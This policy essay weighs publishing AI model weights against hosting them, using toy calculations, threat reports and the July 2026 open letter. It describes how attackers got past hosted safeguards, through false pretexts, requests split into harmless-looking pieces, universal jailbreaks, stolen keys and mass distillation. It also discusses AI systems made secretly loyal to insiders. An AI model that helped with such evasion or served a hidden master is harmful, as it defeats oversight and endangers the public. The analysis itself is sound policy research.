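The calculation so far leaves out any harm from the provider's power over its users. If that power does 1 unit of harm to society for every month of hosting, hosted use brings 6 units a month instead of 7. This lowers the value of hosting first to 576 − 216p and raises the threshold to about 0.4 per cent. Even if the harm is 5 units a month, which is most of the benefit of hosting, the threshold is only about 0.9 per cent.

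Other changes make more difference. Each row of the table changes one assumption in the original example.

| Assumption | Publish now | Host first | Hosting first is better if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 600 − 6000p | 582 − 162p | 0.3% |
| Provider power costs 1 a month | 600 − 6000p | 576 − 216p | 0.4% |
| Hosting prevents only half the harm | 600 − 6000p | 582 − 3162p | 0.6% |
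| The developer could recall open weights after six months and host the model instead | 600 − 762p | 582 − 162p | 3% |
| A rival publishes an equally dangerous model after six months | 600 − 6000p | 582 − 5400p | 3% |
| The provider never publishes the weights | 600 − 6000p | 420 | 3% |

The result depends heavily on open weights being impossible to recall. If a developer could recall them after six months, the threshold would be ten times higher. The result also depends on how much harm a dangerous model does. If the harm were 10 units a month instead of 100, the threshold would be about 4 per cent.

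A rival is a realistic possibility. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* cites a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that open-weight models trail the most advanced models by a few months on cybersecurity. Hosting may therefore delay this harm by months rather than prevent it for five years. If an equally dangerous open model is already available, publishing another adds little or no harm, and the developer should publish regardless of the value of p. Marginal risk is the usual term for the harm that a release adds beyond what people can already do with other models and tools.

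The provider also has to learn something while it waits. Shevlane notes that outside researchers studied GPT-3's truthfulness and biases through its API alone, so people can learn a lot about a model through hosted access. But hosted access may not reveal what someone could do by fine-tuning the weights without restrictions. A provider that is still unsure after six months may never publish, which brings the threshold to 3 per cent. A provider that prefers to keep charging for access may never publish either.

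The most questionable assumption is that the provider's power does only a small amount of harm each month, and that the harm stops when hosting ends. The harm might last much longer if rival companies close while customers are tied to one provider, or if a government gets used to giving that provider orders. Someone who thinks this concentration of power would be permanent could use the same reasoning to argue against hosting. The example doesn't show which permanent harm is more likely.

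### The charge of self-interest

A few days before Amodei's post, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) pointed out that companies selling hosted access gain when governments are suspicious of open models. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, accused Anthropic of lobbying to hobble Chinese competitors that threaten its business. Mike Masnick made a more detailed case on the technology news site Techdirt (2026).

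Masnick mainly objected to Amodei's call for action against industrial-scale distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. Masnick argued that if tests catch dangerous capabilities however a model acquired them, a crackdown on distillation "adds nothing on safety" and only hurts cheaper competitors. This would be right if every developer submitted to the tests, but some may refuse. Slowing those developers down would improve safety somewhat, because hosting prevents harm only until someone publishes an equally dangerous open model. But Amodei defended the measure chiefly as a way to stop China from partly evading limits on its chip supply, and it would also protect Anthropic's revenue.

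Masnick also warned that mandatory testing can turn into box-checking that only the largest companies can afford. The exemption for less capable models partly addresses this objection, since a university with a small model would pay nothing. But a new company that had nearly caught up with Anthropic would pay the full cost, and that is the kind of company most likely to reduce Anthropic's power. A government could avoid this by paying for the tests.

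Masnick thought Amodei was repeating an old mistake about the security of open-source software, where openness has led people to fix flaws faster. He saw little evidence that AI is different, though Seger and colleagues tentatively gave reasons why it might be. Masnick's comparison is more convincing for cyberattacks, where defenders can use the same model to find and repair flaws in their software, than for biology, where they would have to vaccinate people.

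Amodei had anticipated the accusation, writing that a ban on Chinese models "would protect US AI companies from competition, but that has never been my goal" and that the tests he proposed would apply to closed models, including Anthropic's. Masnick thought the denial was too insistent to be convincing. The Decoder was more sympathetic, noting that Amodei had also warned about his own company's models and that those warnings had helped prompt a US ban, which is expensive for a company.

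Financial interest doesn't reliably predict which side a company takes. Google and OpenAI signed the letter in favour of open weights although they depend on the same closed business model as Anthropic, as Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) observed. Nvidia, which led the campaign, sells the processors that people use to run open models. The 2023 paper, whose authors listed no AI developer as an employer, also argued that some models should stay closed, while warning that companies might use safety as an excuse to gain a competitive advantage. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, assessing Anthropic's proposals, found the company's cybersecurity concerns credible, but thought that restricting access might favour large AI companies and would not keep advanced capabilities from sophisticated actors.

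A provider's releases are better evidence of its motives than its statements. The case for hosting first is much weaker if the provider never opens a model that has proved safe, and Masnick pointed out that Anthropic had not released any open-weight model. Anthropic may have safety reasons for this, but Amodei calls harmless open models a public good, and some of Anthropic's older models are presumably no more dangerous than existing open models. Anthropic could commit to publishing the weights of such models after an independent test. It would lose some revenue, but the commitment would make it harder to accuse the company of self-interest.

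## The case for distributing model weights

People who want developers to publish model weights mostly accept that nobody can take the weights back once they are released. But they think society is in more danger when only a few organisations hold the most capable models, so they defend open weights on grounds of safety as well as freedom and price.

### Howard's argument

In 2023 a group of researchers, many of them with ties to OpenAI or Google, proposed safety standards and possibly licences for companies that develop the most capable models. The machine-learning researcher Jeremy Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, replied that such rules could create a worse danger than the one they address. He reasoned roughly as follows:

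1. A model that can do almost anything can also do harm, and no developer can guarantee otherwise.
2. To satisfy a rule that models must be safe, a developer therefore has to keep the model and offer the public a narrow service based on it.
3. People inside the company still have the full model. They can fine-tune it, study its internals and use it to build better models faster than outsiders can.
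4. If AI becomes extremely powerful, these insiders could become more powerful than any state.
5. Everyone else who wants power will then try to get a full model by training one, stealing one or taking a job that gives them control of one.

Howard expected the full models to end up with large companies, governments and criminals willing to bribe or blackmail an employee, while law-abiding people would have only the restricted service. He also thought a licensing board with the final say over who may build such models could become the most powerful group in the world.

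The argument is strong because it starts from the safety advocates' own assumption that AI could become very dangerous. If they are right, it matters much more who holds it. Howard wrote that licensing is merely unnecessary if AI progress stalls, since ordinary liability law can deal with misuse.

The fifth step is weaker. Howard is right that weights are easy to copy, and that many companies and most governments could afford the $100 million or so that he thought GPT-4 had cost to train. But a thief who bribes an engineer gets one copy and has reasons not to share it, while a public download gives a copy to anyone who wants one. This step therefore supports open weights only if the few who would steal or build a model are more dangerous than the many who would download it. That is plausible if the danger is a seizure of power, but less plausible if it is a biological attack, which might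 need only one of those who downloaded the model to carry it out.

Howard proposed regulating how models are used instead of restricting the models themselves. People who do harm with AI would be liable, and anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it. He argued that developing a model cannot be harmful in itself, because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. However, the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 were unreleased, so rules that cover only finished products would have applied too late.

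He also advised governments not to hurry, citing a forecast that put the chance of transformative AI by 2043 below 1 per cent. Truthout's *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* describes a July 2026 letter, organised by employees of leading AI companies and signed by more than 1,300 people, which warned that those companies may be close to automating AI research. If the signatories are right, governments have less time than Howard thought, but the imbalance of power he feared is also closer.

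### The letter of July 2026

Companies took up parts of this argument in "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", an open letter of 24 July 2026 led by Nvidia and Microsoft. The first 25 signatories included Meta, IBM, Dell, Palantir, Mistral, Mozilla, the Linux Foundation and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Amazon, Google, OpenAI and SpaceX joined after the first day. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by 2 August, and Truthout reported more than 270 a day later.

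The signatories argue for open models on economic and security grounds. They say startups, universities and public institutions can build on an open model without training their own or paying top prices for every task, and can keep control of their data. They also warn that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and that each becomes a single point of failure when society relies on a few of them.

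If a thousand hospitals use one hosted model, one outage or one order to the provider can affect them all. Hospitals that run their own copies avoid this, but copies of the same open model have the same flaws. An attacker who finds a prompt that defeats one copy can use it against the others, and nobody can update them all at once. Using a variety of models across hospitals protects against these shared flaws, and open weights help with this only to the extent that they increase that variety.

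The signatories ask the government to expand access to computing power, pay for shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They don't ask any company to publish a model, so OpenAI and Google could sign without giving up any control over their best systems. *Major tech firms urge US to embrace open weight models* (Ergocun, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the world needs both closed and open models at the frontier. Truthout objects that such an arrangement would spread AI through the economy while a few companies continued to own the most powerful systems. The letter would allow that outcome, which falls well short of the equality Howard wanted.

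### Three benefits of open weights

Supporters often speak of "control" or "sovereignty", and these words cover at least three benefits.

| Benefit | What open weights add | What hosted access can offer instead |
|---|---|---|
| Possession | Nobody can withdraw a copy, and no provider sees how its holder uses it | Contracts that promise notice and privacy, while the provider still runs the model |
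| Inspection and modification | Anyone with the skill can study the model's internals and retrain it | Deeper access for researchers the provider approves, and fine-tuning it has vetted |
| Competition | Any company with the hardware can offer the same model, subject to its licence | Rival providers, if customers can switch between them |

Having the weights matters most to people who cannot rely on a provider's goodwill. Mozilla's *Owners, not renters* compares hosted AI to a rented home whose landlord can change the terms at any time. In *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal. Because the model runs on their phones, no provider can cut these farmers off. In *Openness in AI development* (2026), Franco Giandana Gigena of the digital-rights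 group Access Now points to initiatives in which openness gives people more agency over AI, and presents openness as a path to long-term independence.

The strongest example comes from human-rights work. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (2026), Alex Gladstein imagines a dissident who needs an AI assistant to plan a protest overnight. If she uses a hosted model, the company can read her prompts, a government can demand them and a spy can steal them. She may also be unable to pay, since hosted models generally require a card from a trusted bank. A model on her own laptop avoids these problems. Gladstein, who helps the Human Rights Foundation train activists, accepts that models small enough for a phone are still too weak to run the personal agents activists need. The government can also download the dissident's model and run it on more computers. But she mainly needs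 privacy, and the government's extra computers don't take that away.

Owning a model is different from being able to inspect and modify it, because someone can own a model without understanding it. With the weights, researchers can look for hidden flaws without asking the developer, and a company can adapt the model to its own work. But most developers publish too little for a full inspection. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the account of the training data that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, asks for. Without that account, outsiders can test how a model behaves but cannot trace how it learned to behave that way. *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026) adds that access to a model does not by itself give an organisation the knowledge to steer or replace it.

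Publishing a model's weights can benefit even people who never download them, because it can increase competition between providers. According to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), written by an employee of the signatory company Reflection, three providers handle about 88 per cent of the AI that American companies use through APIs in finished products. Once a developer publishes a model, other companies can host it, and a customer who has a dispute with one host can move to another and keep using the same model. Mozilla reports that on 1 September 2026 the best open model was three points behind the best closed one on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores from many tests, and cost 60 per cent as much. It estimates that open models take about four months on average to match closed ones.

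Krikorian (2026), in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, advises developers who rely on a hosted model to keep an open one ready. This gives them the option to switch, even if they never do. In Mozilla's survey of developers, half used both kinds.

Mozilla reports that only 51 per cent of developers who use open models have put them into a finished product, compared with 63 per cent for closed models. It blames poor tools more than poor models. Most of the leading open models are Chinese, and the Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* warns that Europeans who adopt them uncritically replace one dependency with another. The new dependency is milder in one respect, because a Chinese company can stop publishing new models but cannot take back those that Europeans already have.

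### Exclusive access and coups

Howard feared a gap between insiders and everyone else. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, explains how a small group might exploit such a gap. A traditional coup needs many helpers, and soldiers, officials or engineers can stop it by refusing to take part. AI systems that could do their work would remove this check.

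Davidson and colleagues worry that senior people in an AI company or a government could have sole access to systems with superhuman abilities in strategy, persuasion, weapons design and hacking, and use them to gain power step by step until they could stage a coup. They might not need to control a whole army, since some past coups succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening.

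Exclusive access also worsens two other dangers, according to the summary of *AI-enabled coups*. A head of state could ask the best available system how to fill the army with AI that obeys only him. A chief executive could use it to make other AI systems secretly loyal to him while they appear to serve their users. The risk is greatest when one project is far ahead of the rest.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to their company's next system before anyone outside has it. Without oversight, they could use it for their own ends. The scenario is speculative, but such access is ordinary, because someone inside a company always uses a new model first.

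Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects share their most advanced systems with multiple stakeholders, enforce rules against misuse and audit the systems for secret loyalties. They also want governments to oversee these projects more closely and to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. A company could follow the recommendations for AI projects without publishing its model's weights, for example by giving a legislature, a court or an outside auditor hosted access to the same model that its own executives use.

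Open weights might still help, because they shorten the leading company's head start and let outsiders search a published model for secret loyalties without the company's permission. But they can't reveal anything about a model that the company keeps to itself. If open models arrive four months after closed ones, insiders have a head start of four months plus however long they used the system before selling it.

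Publishing a model could also make some political violence easier. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a 2026 essay on Anthropic's restricted Mythos model, calls the limits on access sensible because they bought time to strengthen defences. It warns that when open models match Mythos's hacking ability, fewer people will be needed to cause targeted political disruption. Fear of coups is therefore a reason to be careful about universal access as well as to oppose exclusive access.

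### Attackers and defenders

The letter's most disputed claim is that openness improves security. The signatories argue that attackers will use advanced AI in any case, so defenders need comparable models to find and repair weaknesses first. They add that many teams studying an open model will find more of its flaws and develop better safeguards.

A simple calculation shows what the first claim requires. Suppose that N groups want to attack hospital networks and that a share s of them already have a capable model. Each group with such a model succeeds k times a year. Without a release, hospitals suffer Nsk successful attacks. After a release, every group has the model but so does every defender, and defenders stop a share d of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The number of successful attacks is then Nk(1 − d). The release reduces attacks only if:

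s + d > 1

If 80 per cent of attackers already have such a model, the release makes hospitals safer as long as defenders use it to stop more than 20 per cent of attacks. If only 10 per cent have one, defenders must stop more than 90 per cent.

Supporters of open weights usually argue that s is high. Krikorian points out that revocation is part of a company's contract with its customers, and says the people Amodei worries about "were never customers". The quoted claim goes too far, since Anthropic banned customers in 2026 for work that could have supported biological weapons. But Krikorian is right that banning someone achieves little if they can download a model nearly as good. In cybersecurity, where open models are only months behind, s may rise quickly after each new closed model appears.

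This argument is somewhat circular, however, since attackers have capable models partly because other developers have published them. Each developer can truthfully say that its own release adds little to what attackers can do, even though the releases together add a great deal.

The value of d is harder to estimate. Hosted models already help many defenders, so d should count only the extra protection that comes from having the weights. Verification programmes suit large security companies, but they are less useful to a volunteer who maintains a small piece of software and never applies, or to an organisation that cannot send confidential code to a provider. Filters also make mistakes, as Hugging Face found when hosted models refused to help it investigate the break-in. These mistakes do more harm to defenders who need an answer within hours than to attackers, who can plan ahead and choose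 a model that will not refuse.

In his post for Anthropic, Amodei agrees with the signatories that open weights expand access, give customers more control and strengthen competition for at least some uses. He disputes only their security claims, and thinks openness is at least as likely to favour attackers and make safeguards harder to develop.

The best reply is that his main example, the slow work of vaccination, comes from biology, whereas a maintainer who repairs a flaw in software can copy the repair to millions of machines almost for free. This makes a high d possible for software whose users install updates promptly. It does much less for a hospital with old equipment that nobody updates, and an attacker can use an open model to find such hospitals. The signatories give no estimate of s or d, so they have shown that openness could help defenders, but not that it generally does.

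### Biological weapons

Biology does not appear in the July letter. Its signatories discuss attackers and defenders only in cybersecurity, where their argument works best.

To guard against biological attacks, Howard proposed protecting the places and machines an attacker would need, such as chemical laboratories and benchtop DNA printers. He argued that if an AI model can find a way to misuse a machine, defenders can use AI to find it too. He admitted that securing every DNA printer would be "a big job", but thought it smaller and less invasive than restricting all the world's computers.

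Defenders who find a dangerous route still have to close it. If Amodei is right that widely available materials could be enough, there may be no special equipment for them to secure. Both s and d would then be low, since few attackers could do this already and defenders could not stop many attackers in time.

Howard's comparison also makes the alternative look harder than it is. As long as only a few companies can train the most capable models, a government can regulate those companies and leave everybody else's computers alone. Howard answered that thousands of people could pool their gaming computers to train a model. To prevent this, a government would have to watch private machines. But the volunteers would matter only if they matched the largest data centres, and Howard acknowledged that the effort would be difficult to organise.

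Supporters concede that open weights are risky. Howard wrote that open source is "not a silver bullet". The July signatories accept that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* acknowledges that malicious people can abuse open models, but replies that the same is true of proprietary ones. This doesn't show that the risks are equal.

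The signatories also want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". This standard is reasonable for fraud or spam, where society can observe the damage and then respond. But a pandemic weapon might kill a great many people the first time it is used outside a laboratory. For biology, the standard makes sense only if its supporters count a failed safety test before a model's release as demonstrated harm.

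## How much misuse hosted controls prevent

The case for hosting dangerous models assumes that providers can stop much of the misuse, while people who favor publishing weights assume that providers mostly can't. Several years of threat reports now give some evidence on this. But catching and banning a malicious user prevents harm only if the ban comes early enough and the user can't do the same thing with another model.

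### What monitoring has caught

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state was using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into computer networks. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology corporations, financial institutions and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

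The operators got Claude to cooperate by claiming to work for cybersecurity firms that were testing defences. They also divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked harmless one at a time. Claude's refusals therefore didn't stop them, and monitoring caught the campaign only because it went on for so long. Anthropic spent the next ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims. It has not published the campaign's start date, so outsiders cannot work out how long Anthropic took to notice. There is also evidence that the attackers handed their access to other teams, and banning Claude accounts does not remove those teams from a victim's network.

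Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, ranging from fake dating apps to a guided rocket. Anthropic rarely gives the time between the first misuse and the ban, but a few cases show how long an operation could last.

| Operation | How long it used Claude | What it did in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group | About three weeks on one stolen API key | Attacked further organisations, including a French retail chain |
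| A French-speaking hacktivist working alone | A month, entirely on stolen keys | Got into at least 14 of 42 targets, including political organisations |
| A researcher planning bird flu experiments | Several weeks | Exchanged thousands of messages, all with Anthropic's weakest models |
| Alibaba, copying Claude's abilities | Up to three months, from May to July | Collected more than 151 million exchanges |

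One of the ShinyHunters breaches took only hours from first access to bulk theft. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes a case from Google's threat researchers in which an attacker planned, built and ran a campaign in less than six hours and compromised thousands of passwords and other credentials. Only a filter that works in real time can prevent a campaign this fast, though monitoring that takes days can still prevent the attacker's next one.

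Attackers are also getting faster. In September 2026, Google had not seen anyone use a fully autonomous attack system against real targets. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* reports that by November, Google had identified a tool that analysed and exploited weaknesses without human involvement, and had linked it to activity against French websites.

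Influence operations take longer to succeed, so providers have more time to stop them. Anthropic may see a campaign while its operators are still writing the material, whereas a social media company usually sees it once it is circulating. One network used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles, and Anthropic says it disrupted the network before the sites built a real audience. But the sites were publishing coordinated articles by 11 September 2025, and Anthropic acted in December at the earliest. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, used Claude for his articles and spread false claims about Moldova's president before the parliamentary election of 28 September 2025. Anthropic removed his account too late to affect the vote.

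OpenAI disrupted more than 40 malicious networks between February 2024 and October 2025, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. In October 2026 it announced that it had disrupted two more, one Iranian and one Russian. Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* reports that the Iranian operation had placed almost 100 articles under the names of seven invented journalists. The Russian operation worked through a fake research centre in Latin America, and OpenAI rated it five on a six-point scale, its highest rating so far. But Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, points out that much of what the centre published was original research by local employees who apparently didn't know who they worked for. Such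 an organisation loses a useful tool when it is banned from ChatGPT, but it keeps its staff and its website.

### Providers report on themselves

Almost all the evidence on how much misuse hosted controls prevent comes from the companies that run them. Anthropic says that its published cases are notable examples rather than typical misuse. It also analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 67.3 per cent had used AI to make offensive tools such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). This analysis covers only the attackers Anthropic caught, and nobody can calculate a detection rate from it because the number Anthropic missed is unknown.

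A provider has reasons to publish its successes and stay quiet about its failures. It may also prefer to publish cases that suit its business. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), for example, described a covert network of Chinese origin that campaigned against new data centres in the United States. The network may well have existed, but OpenAI needs those data centres and chooses which of its investigations to publish.

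Outsiders can confirm some cases. Microsoft independently described the hotel wi-fi attacks that Anthropic attributes to a Russian espionage group. Anthropic found another Russian operation, based in the Central African Republic, only after a tip from investigators at the All Eyes on Wagner project. The tip supports Anthropic's account of that operation, but it means the company's monitoring had missed it.

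Cases like these could help to estimate how much a provider misses. Suppose a provider finds 50 campaigns and outside investigators, working independently, find 20, including 10 the provider already knew about. The provider has caught half of the outsiders' sample. If that sample is representative, the provider has caught half of all campaigns, so there are about 100 in total and it has missed about 50. Ecologists use the same method to count fish. The method would probably overstate the share caught, because careless campaigns are easier for everyone to find, but even an estimate that is too high would be better than none. Providers could also let an auditor run harmless test campaigns under false names and publish the share they catch.

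### How attackers get past the controls

The best independent evidence on safeguards comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before and after release. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the institute reported finding a "universal" jailbreak, which works across a range of forbidden requests, in every system it tested. The effort required varied widely. For biological misuse, its experts needed about 10 minutes to find one for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later.

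That is roughly a fortyfold increase, and it should deter people who are curious or impatient. A state or a determined criminal could still devote seven hours of an expert's time to the task. In practice they would need longer, because they risk losing the account with every failed attempt, and the provider may fix the weakness afterwards. But the comparison covers two models and one subject, so it doesn't show that safeguards have improved this much everywhere.

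Attackers can often get help without a universal jailbreak by making each request look innocent. One Iranian user of Claude was building malware and fake login pages. Anthropic reports that Claude refused nine out of ten of his openly malicious requests but was less consistent when he broke the work into smaller sessions. A weapons group in Yemen used the same approach to get help with software for guiding a rocket. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many, but not all, of the group's requests. The group's test firing appears to have failed, and Anthropic banned the accounts. By then the group had built simulation software that runs without Claude and that no provider can revoke.

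Revocation also depends on the provider recognizing the people it has banned. A propagandist in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts. Other attackers used keys stolen from legitimate customers, which made their activity look like the customer's own. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries covert access to Claude, but he was back within days and the platform's users continued to reach Claude. Anthropic's classifiers had blocked requests from some of the virologists for help with research that could make the chikungunya virus more transmissible.

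Anthropic doesn't claim that these scientists meant harm, and it is hard to say which of their requests a provider should refuse. Another covert user had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifiers let it through because the stated aim was to weaken a virus, but the same knowledge could help someone keep a virus dangerous.

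Restricting a model to trusted partners gives attackers fewer accounts to abuse, but each partner is another way in. In April 2026, outsiders gained unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview, reportedly through a third-party vendor. Anthropic had limited the model to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Anthropic later identified a Russian-speaking criminal who attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried, without success, more than a dozen routes to an unreleased Claude model. Unauthorised access to a hosted model is much less serious than a leak of its weights, because the provider can close the account.

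Copying a model's abilities is harder to undo. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect some 16 million exchanges with Claude and copy its abilities by training on its answers. Anthropic strengthened its defences, but the copying grew. The September report describes campaigns by seven Chinese companies. The largest, by Alibaba, reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to another.

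These are a company's accusations against its competitors, though Anthropic says it has high confidence in them. Google (2026) also reported frequent extraction attacks on its models by private companies around the world. Copying matters for misuse because a copy doesn't inherit the original's safeguards, and some of these companies publish their models' weights. Anthropic's research suggests that a copy can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even if the answers taken from the original contain little about either subject.

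The controls did work in some cases. Zhipu, the company behind the GLM models, tried to copy the cyber abilities of Claude Fable, gave up because of the model's safeguards, and turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and a model from another American company. The bird flu researcher in the table used Anthropic's weakest models because classifiers on the stronger ones block such work. Anthropic estimates that this greatly reduced the help he got. It has seen no attempts to copy its Mythos models, which the public cannot use. Strict controls on a company's best model therefore seem to work fairly well if attackers can't get what they want from a weaker model.

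### What hosting adds when open models follow

The debate on open weights centres on how much risk open models add to that from closed models, search engines and other existing technology. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued that critics of open models should show this marginal risk. Their method is to take a specific threat, such as phishing emails, and assess how common it already is and how well existing defences work. They then assess what open models add and how hard it would be to defend against the addition. When they applied the method to the research available at the time, they found too little evidence to determine the marginal risk for most threats.

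Models have improved a great deal since then, but the reasoning still holds and also applies to hosting. Hosting hasn't prevented an attack if the attacker then carries it out with a different model.

The threat reports describe several attackers doing this or preparing to. The chikungunya platform sent more permissive models biology requests that Claude would refuse. One espionage group used software that let it switch between Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's Codex. Someone linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. Infobae's *OpenAI revela los usos indebidos de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused, but that the account later asked it to polish status reports on the same campaign, so the refusal evidently hadn't stopped the work. The wider operation also ran Chinese open models locally, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious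 uses of AI* (2026) concludes more generally that attackers may use different models at different points in an operation.

Many attackers steal keys, buy access from criminal resellers or invent companies to use hosted models, when they could legally download an open model. This suggests that open models aren't yet good enough for everything they want to do. But attackers may also want stolen keys because they provide free computing power and hide the attacker behind somebody else's name. Google's researchers call the cost of premium models and computing one of the main barriers to criminal use of AI, and someone who runs a large open model has to pay for computing too. The reports can't show which motive matters more, because a criminal who uses only an open model on his own machine never appears in a provider's records.

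If hosting is the only thing that prevents a kind of attack, the protection lasts roughly until open models catch up with closed ones. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that open models trail the best closed models by about four months. The UK AI Security Institute puts the gap on cyber tasks at four to seven months.

The size of the benefit is easy to write down. Let r be the number of serious attacks a month that free access to a new capability would cause, c the share of them that hosted controls stop, and g the gap in months. Then:

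attacks prevented = r × c × g

If there were 10 attempted attacks a month and controls stopped 80 per cent of them (both figures are invented), hosting would prevent 32 attacks over a four-month gap and 56 over a seven-month gap. Making the controls perfect would prevent 8 more attacks over the four-month gap, and so would extending that gap by a month without improving the controls. Once a provider's filters are reasonably good, it may therefore do more for safety by slowing the companies that copy its models than by improving the filters. This strengthens the safety argument for Amodei's campaign against distillation, although nobody has shown how much of the progress in open models comes from copying.

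Under the formula, protection ends all at once, which is too pessimistic because an open model of the same ability may need expensive hardware, and criminals take time to adopt new tools. The published gaps are averages over many tasks, so open models may be further behind, or closer, on the skill a particular attack requires. The gap could also widen if the companies that now publish strong models stopped.

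Hosting also provides new protection with each closed model, because for some months only people the provider has admitted can use the model's new capabilities. At any time, hosting therefore withholds the latest four to seven months of progress from anyone the provider can keep out. This delay helps a lot if the newest models are much more dangerous than their predecessors, or if defenders use the time to prepare. It helps much less if progress is gradual and nobody prepares, because attackers always have a model that is only slightly out of date.

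These figures support the version of the earlier calculation, about whether to host a model before publishing it, in which a rival publishes an equally dangerous model after six months. The threshold in that version is about 3 per cent, which is still low for a model that might help someone start a pandemic but more demanding for one whose main risk is slightly better phishing.

### A laboratory trial with novices

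Hosted controls are sometimes only one of the barriers to misuse. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon has to do laboratory work, and a beginner might be unable to do it even with excellent instructions from an AI model.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work either with AI models or with the internet alone. Between June and August 2025, the participants attempted laboratory tasks that together represent the process of producing a virus from its genetic material. The researchers' main measure, chosen in advance, was completion of the whole process. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent of participants completed it, compared with 6.6 per cent in the internet group.

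Mid-2025 models did not make beginners competent virologists. More than 90% of participants in both groups failed, which suggests that practical skill was a much bigger obstacle than access to information. For this kind of misuse, the protection would not have disappeared as soon as open models matched the closed models of 2025.

The trial is weaker evidence that AI gave no help at all. The percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76, so one more or one fewer success would change the result noticeably. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better, which is compatible with AI nearly doubling a novice's chance of success. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, against 55.3 per cent of the internet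 group. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so there may have been no benefit.

Newer models may help more. Anthropic says its tests clearly showed that its 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4, could not meaningfully assist a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. It says it can no longer give the same assurance about its current models. With open models four to seven months behind closed ones, those available at the end of 2026 should be roughly as capable as closed models from the middle of that year. Anyone can now download a model considerably stronger than what the trial's participants used. The trial does not establish an upper limit on how much such a model could help a novice, especially one who can show it photographs of a failed experiment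 and ask what went wrong.

It also doesn't cover trained scientists. The virologists in Anthropic's cases already had laboratories and practical skills, and they wanted Claude to speed up their planning, analysis and writing. A model that can't teach a beginner to grow cells might still save an expert weeks of work. Trained scientists are the hardest users for hosted controls to handle, because their requests look like ordinary research and often are.

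A larger trial with current models would do more to settle the argument than another year of threat reports. It would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as Hong and colleagues had, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6 per cent. The results would also have to come out within months, before the models tested were out of date.

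## Whether distributing weights disperses power

Hosted controls prevent some misuse, but they also give the provider power over lawful users. Publishing the weights takes away much of that power, though Shevlane gives two reasons to doubt that it also spreads power among many people.

### Freedom and power

His first reason draws on the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld, who distinguished several things people call "rights". Someone has a freedom if they have no duty to refrain from an action, and a power if they can change what other people may do. A shopkeeper is free to close early, while a city council may have the power to make every shop close early. A person who downloads a model becomes free to use it as they like, but gets no power over how anyone else uses it.

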